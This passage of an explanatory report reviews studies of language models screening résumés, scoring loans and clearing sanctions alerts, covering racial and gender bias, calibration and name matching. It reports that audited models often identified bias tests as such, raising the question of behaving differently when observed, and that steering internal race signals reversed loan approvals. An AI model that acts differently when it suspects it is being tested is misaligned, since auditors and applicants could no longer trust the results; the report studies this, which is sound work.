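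Shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by only 0.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. The hiring ratings came closest to showing a bias, with Black names scoring 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale. Four of the five models rated Black names higher, so a small advantage may exist.

The order in which candidates were listed mattered at least as much as their names. The first-listed candidate gained about 0.11 rank positions, roughly twice the largest racial or gender effect on the same scale, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that position matters more. Roy and colleagues instead found a preference for résumés that came later.

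### What the null result rules out

A study can fail to find bias because there is none or because it collected too little data. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their method by planting known disparities in the triage rankings. When they planted a disparity of 0.50 positions, the analysis recovered 0.48, and for 0.25 it recovered 0.19. It also came close for 0.10 and 0.05, but the margins of error included zero. The method can find large biases reliably but could miss small ones.

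They also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. For rankings, they set the margin at 0.067 positions, the largest racial difference in Lukk's rankings. The original hiring data were not precise enough, so they had the models fill 12,000 more places on ranked lists. They disclose that they decided to do this after seeing the first result. With the additional data, they could rule out an average difference between Black and White names of more than 0.052 positions, or one place in about every 19 rankings.

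This conclusion holds for hiring only. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking differences the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions. Both are larger than 0.067, so a penalty as large as Lukk's could have gone unnoticed. The ratings were more precise and excluded an effect of the size Lukk reported in all three fields. (The section "Lending decisions" covers experiments with mortgage applications.)

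### Why the studies disagree

The studies use different names and profiles, as well as models of different ages. A mistake in pairing names with profiles can look like discrimination. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, rewording the prompt seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. They then found that the Black names had appeared on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points.

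Random variation can look like discrimination too. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe an error in an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six demographic groups with the gap between two runs of the same application. The first gap will usually be larger even without any bias, just as the highest and lowest of six dice usually differ by more than two dice do. With six groups and no real disparity, the error makes the gap between groups look about 2.25 times as large as the noise.

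After correcting this, Morla and colleagues found small group differences in four of 34 tests, all in hiring. Profiles with white men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Of all their claims, the direction of this effect is the one they would most expect a replication to overturn. Vohra and Ravikiran took their profiles from the same collection but used different names and mostly different models.

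The context in a prompt can matter more than the candidates' names or profiles. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no bias when simple hiring prompts warned models against discrimination. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, led to differences in interview rates of up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For example, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11% when the prompt included details about Meta.

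The effect of these details was hard to predict. Given Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6% to 9% when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and returned when Karvonen and Marks also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference.

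This makes Vohra and Ravikiran's study less reassuring, because it used minimal prompts much like the ones that produced almost no bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests. Karvonen and Marks tested older models, though, and newer ones may be less sensitive to such details. Testing the newer models with realistic prompts would help settle the question.

### When a model recognises the test

A model might also show less bias in an audit because it detects the test. Four résumés that are identical except for names from four racial groups are an obvious test, and the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study ranked all such candidates equally. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

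The models also ranked the candidates equally when four otherwise identical résumés differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and called those requests bias tests just as often, so these responses don't establish that the models were hiding a preference. The prompt allowed ties, and a tie is the right answer for equally qualified candidates, so we can't tell from the result whether the models were being fair or careful.

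Vohra and Ravikiran based their ranking results on disguised tests instead, in which the four applications also differed in quality. When answering in their own words, models described only 2% of these as bias tests. When given a multiple-choice question, they identified 70% as bias tests, but they also identified 74% of similar lists that contained no racial or gender comparison as bias tests. Offering "a test of fairness" as an option evidently prompted many models to choose it.

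Gao's results are less likely to reflect models recognizing a bias test, because each model saw only one candidate at a time. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, no model spontaneously described an application shown on its own as a bias test.

### The case that bias based on names has shrunk

The best evidence of improvement comes from the newest models. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant preference by race or gender in tens of thousands of pairs, and five models from several companies showed no clear difference in Vohra and Ravikiran's tests. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol with 572 real résumés in 11 occupations. Adding a name or stating the candidate's gender, ethnicity or region of origin had no significant effect on either model's average scores or rankings.

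Field experiments have found that human employers favour White names, so replacing a biased recruiter with one of these models could reduce this kind of discrimination. Most of the remaining gaps favour groups that employers have historically disadvantaged, but preferring a Black or female candidate over others with identical qualifications is still unequal treatment.

Similar average scores across groups are less reassuring if the model scores the same résumé differently each time. Ul Haq and colleagues ran the unchanged résumés seven times and compared each run's five highest-scoring candidates with the five that had the best average scores. On average, GPT-6 Luna's shortlist missed 30% of the top five by average score, and GPT-6.1 Sol's missed 18%. Changing the names or other details altered the shortlists about as much as rerunning the unchanged résumés did, so random variation could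 hide a modest bias. Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, was steadier and showed significant group differences, but none exceeded 0.4 points out of 100.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that a model may also seem neutral because it fails to make stable, relevant distinctions between candidates, so an employer needs to check criterion validity as well as fairness.

### Signals that a name swap misses

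A name audit can't show how a model responds to the rest of a résumé. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this on 18 models, using résumés for 100 jobs in Singapore. Each version omitted the name and listed languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from one of four ethnic groups. One version might mention Malay and volunteering at a mosque, and another Mandarin and building computers.

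The models could infer ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages, and gender from the activities and hobbies. They tended to favour Chinese and Caucasian men and to rank Malay and Indian women near the bottom. When the models compared each version with the same résumé without the added details, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. The disadvantage fell mostly on minorities, unlike in most recent US name audits.

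Some of these details could be relevant to a job, as when a robotics club may suggest technical interest. But none of the jobs required a particular language, and when languages were the only difference, the version with Chinese-associated languages still won most often in all four models tested. Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotypical details, so the gap measures how vulnerable the models are to such cues, not how much discrimination occurs in real hiring.

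In the US, a candidate's college can also suggest their race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to otherwise anonymous résumés, naming either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges.

Most name audits don't test for age, though a graduation date reveals it. Bone and colleagues found that post-training made models 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of ten models shifted in this direction. For one family of models, they traced the change to the stage that trains models on example answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in judging skills and experience, so a developer can't skip it without losing that improvement.

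Dialect may matter most when applicants write messages or answer interview questions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of signalling race and gender, using 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. Names usually produced little difference between Black and White users, but African American Vernacular English often produced a larger one. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals of race led to opposite conclusions about which group did better. An audit using only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals 32% of the time.

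One model's advice changed with the writer's dialect, even though it never identified the writer as Black when asked. It may have been reacting to the grammar itself, which could still disadvantage Black applicants. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found bias in decisions about people who speak German dialects. Neither study tested résumé screening.

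Ul Haq and colleagues note that their test left out signals such as career gaps, schools and affiliations. A gap of several years may suggest that an applicant took time off to raise children, so a model that penalised such gaps could disadvantage women even if their names had no effect on its output.

Removing names doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Anzenberg and colleagues found larger racial differences for general-purpose models than for Eightfold's own product, even though Eightfold's software had already removed the names. The study compared real applicants, so differences in their qualifications could also have contributed.

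Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models themselves. They located the patterns in each model's internal activity that distinguish Black from White and male from female candidates, and set them to a neutral midpoint while the model read each résumé. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5%. The gaps caused by college affiliations shrank too, which suggests that the models had been responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so an employer can use it with a downloaded model but not with an ordinary chatbot account.

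## Lending decisions

Unlike most employers, lenders have a record of how their past decisions turned out. A bank that made 50,000 loans five years ago knows which of those borrowers repaid. It can use that record to estimate the risk of lending to new applicants and to check any model it is considering.

### What a credit score estimates

A credit score estimates the probability that a borrower will default. The lender first defines default, for example as falling 90 days behind on payments within a year. It then takes a large set of past loans and fits a model that links what it knew about each applicant to what happened later. Logistic regression, the traditional method, uses this formula:

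ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of default, each x is a fact such as income or the number of missed payments, and each b is a weight. A program chooses the weights that best fit the defaults in the records. Boosted trees, a newer method, add up the results of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Three-digit US credit scores put such estimates on a scale where higher numbers mean lower risk.

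When a chatbot scores a loan application 72 out of 100, nobody has fitted that score to repayment data. It might mean a 72% chance of repayment, or a general rating of how well the application is presented.

"Approve" is even less informative, because it combines an estimate of risk with a limit on how much risk to accept. If the lender earns G on a repaid loan and loses L on a default, a loan is worth making when the probability of default, p, is below G ÷ (G + L). With a gain of $1,000 and a loss of $9,000, the limit is 10%. A chatbot that has neither figure could match that limit only by luck.

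### Calibration and the cutoff

If a lender's scores are calibrated, about 10% of the loans with a predicted risk of 10% should default. The invented example below sorts 1,000 loans into five bands and uses the same gain and loss as above.

| Predicted risk | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual default rate | Result of approving the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 4 | 6 | 3% | $140,000 profit |
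| 4% | 200 | 8 | 12 | 6% | $80,000 profit |
| 7% | 200 | 14 | 28 | 14% | $80,000 loss |
| 12% | 200 | 24 | 44 | 22% | $240,000 loss |
| 25% | 200 | 50 | 80 | 40% | $600,000 loss |

The scores rank the bands correctly but understate the risk in each. With a 10% limit on predicted risk, the lender approves the first three bands. It expects to make $60,000 on the third but loses $80,000, which reduces the $220,000 profit from the first two bands to $140,000. Correcting the scores would prevent this loss without changing any applicant's place in the ranking.

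If the scores overstate risk, the lender turns away people who would have repaid. This error is harder to notice than understating risk, because the lender never makes those loans and so never finds out that they would have been repaid.

A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual rates, weighted by the number of loans. In the example it is 7 percentage points. Scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not separate safe borrowers from risky ones, for example if a lender gives every applicant the average default rate. Evaluators therefore also report the AUC, which here measures how well the scores rank defaulters above borrowers who repaid.

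Fitted models can be badly calibrated too. In *CredWise* (2026), the raw probabilities from a boosted-tree model had a calibration error of 28.6 points on data from 2018, when only 15.75% of borrowers defaulted. Adjusting the probabilities reduced the error to 5.9 points and left the ranking unchanged. The adjusted probabilities were still only slightly more accurate than predicting the average default rate for everyone, with a Brier score (the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome) of 0.127 compared with 0.133. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports calibration errors of 2.1 to 4.7 points for an adjusted model on home-equity loans. A lender with enough past loans can adjust a chatbot's scores in the same way, but it could use those loans to fit an ordinary credit model instead.

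### Language models against fitted models

Two studies compared general-purpose models with models fitted to lending data, giving both the same facts about real borrowers. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, a US lending platform. They fitted boosted trees to 80% of the loans and asked three small language models for a probability of repayment, without giving them any examples. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) used records of 30,000 credit card customers. They fitted their models to 24,000 of these records, gave Claude Sonnet 5 only 12 examples, and tested all the models on the same 2,000 other customers.

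| Borrowers | Language model | AUC | Fitted model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | Three small models, no examples | 0.61–0.67 | Boosted trees | 0.73 |
| Credit card | Claude Sonnet 5, 12 examples | 0.72 | Logistic regression | 0.73 |
| Credit card | Claude Sonnet 5, 12 examples | 0.72 | Random forest | 0.79 |
| Credit card | Claude Sonnet 5 with the forest's estimate | 0.78 | Random forest | 0.79 |

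Claude performed almost as well as logistic regression with a tiny fraction of the data, which could matter to a new lender with few records. An established lender would do better with a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. Datta and Prahallad turned off Claude's extended reasoning and used a single set of examples, so Claude might score higher with a different configuration.

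Claude caught 47% of the defaulters, compared with the forest's 37%. Based on the published rates, Claude caught about 44 more defaulters than the forest but wrongly flagged about 107 more customers who did not default. This seems to reflect a difference in the cutoff for flagging customers rather than in skill. When Datta and Prahallad repeated defaulters in the forest's training data, it caught 56% of defaulters in a larger test set.

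As the last row of the table shows, Claude's ranking became almost as good as the forest's when its prompt included the forest's probability and verdict. Adding Claude's answers to the forest's inputs did not improve the forest's results.

Both studies measured how well the models ranked borrowers, and Datta and Prahallad give no calibration figures. Calibration is hard to judge for a single borrower, who either defaults or doesn't, so nobody can tell whether a prediction of 12% was right. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, avoided this by simulating companies whose true risk they could calculate. One was a healthcare company with strong cash flow that depended on three customers for 80.7% of its revenue, and its probability of default was 12.3%. Sixteen models read short memos about such companies, along with 25 sample memos that stated the outcome. The measure of error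 compares the true probability p with the model's answer q:

KL divergence = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

For the healthcare company, answering 15% would give an error of 0.003, and answering 30% would give an error of 0.088. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest average error on credit risk. More examples with known outcomes also improved the credit estimates of Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text. This suggests that a lender should supply past outcomes even when it only prompts a model. But the companies were simulated, so the test can't show how accurate Sonnet 5.5 would be on a bank's real customers.

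A lender that already has a good fitted score may gain little from a better one. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), logistic regression had an AUC of 0.890 and boosted trees 0.894. A version of logistic regression reached 0.900 with daily data but only 0.892 with month-end data, so most of the gain came from the more detailed records. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that combining several models to improve the ranking reduced the cost of wrong decisions by less than 2% at the chosen cutoff. The strongest argument for a language model is therefore that it can use information the fitted score leaves out.

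### Reading what applicants write

*Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) found that adding the text of loan applications to the usual structured data can significantly improve predictions of default. Language-processing software turned the text into numbers, and a fitted model such as logistic regression combined them with the structured data. The study also tested text that ChatGPT had first refined. With the refined text, most models ranked borrowers better by two measures, including AUC, but worse by two others, so it is unclear whether the refining helped.

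The improvement came from a model fitted to identify which kinds of text went with default. A chatbot can recognise that an applicant missed payments because of a hospital stay, but estimating how often people with that explanation go on to repay requires loan records. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* points out that the lender may also have to explain how the text contributed to a refusal (see "Rights to notice, reasons and appeal").

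### Race in mortgage recommendations

A model that reads the whole application may also pick up information that the lender must not use. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, using 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or White and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. The prompt also listed details such as income, debts and property value. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge, between 3% and 10%.

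According to regressions in the August 2025 version of the paper, the model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical White applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. For approval, describing an applicant as Black had about the same effect as lowering a White applicant's credit score by 120 points. The gaps were largest for applicants with low credit scores.

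| Credit score | Approval gap, in points | Interest rate gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 654 | 13.3 | 0.47 |
| 715 | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| 776 | 3.7 | 0.24 |

On an average loan of $334,000, a Black applicant with a score of 654 would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years. The approval gap was also wider for applicants with more debt relative to their income, reaching about 15 points for those one standard deviation above the average.

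In real US mortgage lending, according to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, applicants' risk factors explain most of the racial gap in refusals. They leave 1 to 2 points, and risk factors that the researchers couldn't observe directly account for at least some of that. GPT-4 Turbo's gap was much larger, but the prompt stated the applicant's race, which lenders collect for monitoring and may not use in the decision. (The section "Rights to notice, reasons and appeal" covers the 2026 change to US fair-lending rules.)

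Bowen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with names in place of a stated race. The gaps shrank to 1.3 points for approval and 0.10 points for interest rates. When they instead named a city with a high or low share of Black residents, the approval gap was no longer significant, but the interest rate gap was still 0.06 points. These smaller gaps are more realistic for a lender that leaves race out of the prompt but includes the name and address.

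When the prompt told the model to "use no bias in making this decision", the approval gap disappeared at all credit scores and the interest rate gap fell by about 60%, to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap. A lender that tested only approvals would have missed the interest rate gap that remained under the first instruction.

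In a separate test on 1,000 loans that lenders had approved, with race left out of the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's suggested interest rates predicted late payments better than the lenders' own pricing. The advantage vanished once Bowen and colleagues accounted for the borrowers' credit scores, so most of the model's ability to predict risk came from the fitted score in its prompt. When they added each borrower's true race, the model suggested rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for White borrowers with similar credit scores, debts and down payments. Similar shares of the two groups fell behind on payments, which suggests that the higher rates were unjustified, but that comparison is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 8 points in either direction.

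### Eight models from 2024, and newer ones

The experiment covered eight models available in April 2024: two versions of Claude 3, two of Llama 3, two of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. All eight suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, by 0.07 to 0.47 percentage points. Gaps in approval rates varied much more. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a 32-point lower approval rate for Black applicants, while GPT-4 showed no significant gap. The Llama models showed no clear gap, but they approved at least 99% of all applications, so they barely distinguished between applicants.

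Claude 3 Opus had an approval gap of 9.8 points. It also gave a usable answer for nearly all White applicants but only 74% of Black applicants, even after up to ten attempts. It often declined to answer on the grounds that race should not be a factor. In a decision pipeline, this could delay Black applicants' files or send more of them to manual review. An audit that counted only completed answers would miss this difference in response rates.

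Evidence from newer models is more encouraging, but it comes from different tests. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models from 2026 and found no significant racial differences in lending, although their ranking test could have missed a moderate difference. Their study and the 2026 mortgage study described next both used names to indicate race, so neither shows how a current model would respond to a file that states the applicant's race.

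### Equal verdicts and internal signals

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, examined the internal workings of Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model with downloadable weights, while it judged mortgage applications. They created 1,500 pairs of fictional applications for the model. The two applications in each pair differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. Both researchers work for the Bank of England, but the paper does not represent the Bank's views.

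Gemma approved applications at almost the same rate for White names (27.27%) and Black names (27.13%). Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. Approvals also rose with credit scores, so the equal rates did not result from decisions unrelated to credit scores.

Gemma processes text in 48 successive layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the average list for White names from the average list for Black names at each layer. The size of the difference grew from almost nothing to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Even at its peak, the difference was only about 1% of the size of the lists.

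To test whether this signal could affect a decision, the researchers added multiples of it to Gemma's activity while the model processed 32 applications with White names that it had approved. At the highest strength, 40 times the original difference, adding the signal to some of the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into refusals. A signal taken from a late layer and added to a middle one reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of 10. Applications that Gemma had refused rarely became approvals, whichever direction the researchers shifted the model's activity.

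As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting differences were much smaller and reversed far fewer decisions, which supports the view that the signal concerns race and not just a change of name. This evidence isn't conclusive, because multiplying a smaller difference by the same number also makes the intervention on the model weaker.

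Two other models with downloadable weights also gave equal verdicts while the internal difference grew. In Qwen2.5 14B, the intervention worked best on approved applicants with Black names, the reverse of the result in Gemma. In Llama 3.1 8B, it mostly made the answers incoherent. So the signal does not work against the same group in every model.

The experiment shows that a model can give equal verdicts while retaining information about race, and that amplifying this information can change a decision. It doesn't show that Gemma discriminates in ordinary use, because a lender that sends it applications doesn't amplify its internal signals. The 22 split pairs are better evidence of how the model treats applicants under the tested prompt.

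A different prompt could give the signal more influence. Tripathy and Buckmann found rewritten instructions that produced a racial gap without an explicit request to discriminate. They searched for such instructions deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often a lender would write them by accident. But a lender that adds a line about "stable" or "typical" borrowers to its prompt can't rely on a fairness test it ran before the change.

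## Customer checks against sanctions lists and news reports

A bank can learn little from its own records about how well its customer checks work, because if it accepts a sanctioned customer by mistake, it may not find out until a regulator investigates. A lender, by contrast, eventually finds out which of its borrowers default.

### How a name becomes an alert

The UN Security Council, the EU, the UK and the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) all publish sanctions lists. A bank typically checks its customers against them in three steps. A search program looks for listed names that resemble the customer's name and raises an alert for each one. A first-level analyst compares the customer's date of birth and other details with the list entry, then clears the alert or escalates it. An investigator examines the escalated alerts and decides whether the customer is the listed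 person.

Nearly all alerts are false. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 11,846 cases at TikTok Pay, and the user was the listed person in only 156 of them. The company's experts took about 12 minutes per case, or more than 2,300 hours in total on false alerts. While a case is under review, an innocent customer may be unable to open an account or send a payment.

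The opposite mistake is a false clear, in which the analyst dismisses an alert about someone who really is on the list. The bank then breaks the law, even if it acted in good faith. According to WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026), the UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) has not had to prove knowledge or suspicion since June 2022. A lack of fault may reduce the penalty but doesn't rule one out. US law is similarly strict. McGuireWoods, a law firm, describes a $1.72 million penalty against IMG, a school that charged tuition to the parents of two students, apparently without knowing that the parents were on the US list.

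Sometimes the search raises no alert. In February 2023, Bank of Scotland opened an account for a person on the UK sanctions list and processed 24 payments worth over £77,000. Duane Morris' *United Kingdom* (2026) reports that the customer's passport and the list used different Latin spellings of a Cyrillic name. OFSI fined the bank £160,000. OFSI's *Penalty Publication Notice LBG 2026* (2026) attributes the failure to a search that could not match the two spellings and had no added data to help it. The bank's separate check for politically exposed persons, people with prominent public roles, had flagged the customer's name the day before the first payment.

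Search programs handle spelling differences with fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names look. One common measure counts the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into the other.

Similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer name)

Rocci and Ricci are different surnames, but they differ by only one letter in five, so their similarity is 80%. Abd al-Rahman and Abdurrahman are spellings of the same name. Turning one into the other takes four edits, and the longer spelling has 13 characters, so their similarity is only 69%. A bank that flags names with a similarity of 75% or more would get a false alert for the first pair and miss the second.

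### The Federal Reserve staff paper

A language model might do better because it has learned how people abbreviate and respell names. Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, using 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. Both researchers work for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but the paper does not represent the bank's views.

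They paired each name or address with an identical copy, an unrelated one, a variant that should match and a lookalike that should not. GPT-4o helped write the variants and lookalikes. For Havin Bank Limited, the variant was "Havin Bank Ltd" and the lookalike was "Haven Banking Co." Four larger and four smaller models scored every pair from 0 to 100.

At thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92% fewer false alerts on average than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more of the true matches. The smaller models cut false alerts by 80% and detected as many matches as the best fuzzy method, which standardised abbreviations first and combined several measures of similarity. Compared with simpler methods on unedited text, the models' advantage in detection was 40%, so a supplier could make its product look much better by comparing it with a weak method.

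The models were also more than 10,000 times slower than fuzzy matching. The larger ones took three minutes on average for 400 comparisons, while fuzzy matching took about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a cascade. Pairs with a fuzzy score above 98 counted as matches, those below 45 counted as non-matches, and only the pairs in between went to a model. This reduced the larger models' running time by 45% with almost no change in accuracy. They suggest that banks could use models more extensively for opening accounts than for payments, which need an answer almost immediately.

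The paper doesn't cover the problem Bank of Scotland had, because Allen and Hatfield excluded people's names on the grounds that OFAC's lists contain so many phonetic spellings of them. All their examples came from ten countries that use the Latin alphabet, but the most common original languages on the lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, a cautious bank might want someone to look at "Haven Banking Co." before dismissing it.

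### Matching real list entries

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenSanctions records about real people and organisations in many scripts. OpenSanctions combines official lists, and its analysts decide which entries refer to the same person. Its existing rule-based program had an F1 score of 91.3%, and GPT-4o scored 99.0%. F1 gives equal weight to false alerts and missed matches, so it can hide the error that matters most to a bank.

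| Method | F1 | Claimed matches that were correct | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 91.3% | 84.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 98.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 98.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 99.1% | 8.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 beat the rule-based program on F1 but missed almost 14 times as many true matches. The models mainly made errors when names were in different scripts or when a date or identity number was off by one. More than three-quarters of the pairs in the test were true matches, whereas most of a bank's alerts are false matches, so these figures would not apply to a bank.

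The rule-based program's typical mistake was to match records of different people. For example, Pakistan's list includes two men named Khalid Mehmood who have different fathers and national identity numbers, yet the program gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1. A method that reads the whole record can detect the conflict if the record includes those details.

A model can miss a match because of the script the names are written in, even when it is given both names to compare. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 601 pairs of names, asking in Marathi whether the two names in each pair belonged to the same person. The model recognised 35.1% of the true matches in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the script normally used for Marathi. Part of the gap came from a stronger bias towards answering "no" in Devanagari, which a bank could correct by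 adjusting the threshold for counting a pair as a match.

In the TikTok Pay study by He and colleagues, the general-purpose model GPT-4o reviewed real alerts without being told the company's rules. It found 70.5% of the true matches and cleared 65.4% of the false ones, so it missed 46 listed people and left about 4,000 false alerts uncleared. The researchers then built a system that asks human experts when it is unsure and stores their explanations for later cases. With up to 3,121 questions to the experts, this system found 94.3% of the true matches and cleared 88.1% of the false alerts, but it still missed nine listed people.

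### Clearing alerts under a written policy

In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), Mehmet Murat Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, tested open LLMs on the first-level analyst's task, using a written policy and invented customers. The policy allows an analyst to clear an alert only if there is clear evidence that the customer is someone other than the listed person. Either the date of birth must conflict with every date on the list entry, or the name must be a different name, not another spelling of the same one. Small date differences, such as a swapped day and month or one wrong digit in the day, do not count as conflicts.

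Huyut created 12,200 customers. Of these, 1,200 were people on the UK or EU list, many with altered spellings, word order or dates of birth. The other 11,000 included people who shared a listed person's name but not their date of birth, and people who shared the date of birth but had a different, similar-looking family name. Fuzzy matching raised 5,823 alerts. Three models with downloadable weights then judged each alert using the policy, the customer's details and the full list entry.

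For comparison, a simple program applied the policy's date test exactly and treated every name the search found as a possible match. The table's last column covers only listed people for whom the search raised the right alert.

| Method | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened | Listed people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate every alert | 135.5 | 0% |
| Date rule | 24.4 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 1.9% |
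| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 1.5% |

Gemma escalated seven innocent customers, compared with 298 for the date rule. The difference came from customers who shared a listed person's date of birth but had a different family name. The date rule doesn't compare names, so it escalated all of them.

### The error that reversed the safety result

Huyut registered a safety criterion before running the test. A model would pass if its miss rate was less than 2 percentage points above the date rule's, after allowing for the margin of error. All three models passed.

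But the date rule should not have missed anyone, because no listed person was supposed to have a conflicting date of birth. Huyut traced the misses to a bug in the program that created the customers. When changing one digit of a birth day produced an unsuitable number, the program used 18 instead. Someone born on the 30th could therefore become a customer born on the 18th, which counts as a conflict under the policy.

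The bug affected 21 customers. The date rule had followed the policy by clearing their alerts, but the analysis counted these decisions as misses. The models had broken the policy by escalating nearly all of these customers, and the analysis counted those decisions as correct. Once Huyut excluded the 21 customers, the date rule missed nobody and the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%. The upper ends of the margins of error were now between 2.5 and 3.2 points, so no model met the criterion. The corrected result doesn't rule out that the models are more than 2 points worse than the date rule, but it doesn't prove that they all are. Huyut published both the original and corrected versions.

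The three models missed listed people for different reasons. The table leaves out the affected customers.

| Model | Missed, out of 1,097 | Saw a date conflict | Called the name different | Cleared the alert despite its own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

DeepSeek treated small date differences as conflicts, although the policy explicitly ruled this out. Gemma mostly mistook typing errors and changes of word order for different names. In its reasons, Qwen usually correctly identified the name as a variant and the date as compatible, but it still wrongly cleared the alert.

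Huyut concludes that ordinary code should compare the dates. The models assessed them correctly in over 98% of alerts, but code can do so without error. The model would judge only the name, and the bank would escalate the alert if there was any doubt. A program could also check that each decision matches the model's assessment. Human reviewers would sample the cleared alerts, because a mistake there lets a listed person through.

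Huyut did not test this arrangement, but a rough estimate from the recorded misses is that perfect date and consistency checks would have left 3 misses for DeepSeek, 1 for Qwen and 11 for Gemma. Escalating doubtful names should catch some of these, but it would add work. Gemma's workload was low because it readily classified names as different, which also caused most of its misses. Larger models might do better, since the three in the study were of moderate size and ran with reasoning turned off.

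### Listed people whom the search never found

The search step missed more listed people than any model did. Fuzzy matching failed to raise the right alert for 83 of the 1,200, while no model missed more than 25 of the rest. Fuzzy matching found every exact name and known alias, but missed 31% of the Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names and 9.5% of the Turkish spellings of Cyrillic names.

Huyut then added a second search using an embedding model, which can compare names across scripts. This reduced the misses to 26% for Arabic-origin names and 4% for Cyrillic ones, but increased alerts to 7,383. The study deliberately included many difficult spellings, so a bank's overall miss rate would probably be different. A better model at the first-level step can't review an alert that the search never raises, so the bank has to add spelling variants to the search or improve the search method.

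### Attaching a namesake's crimes to a customer

Banks also look for news reports that link a customer to crime, which is called adverse media screening. News articles are harder to match to a customer than official records are, because articles often omit dates of birth and identity numbers. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank built a system at the University of Luxembourg to automate this check, and describe it in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026).

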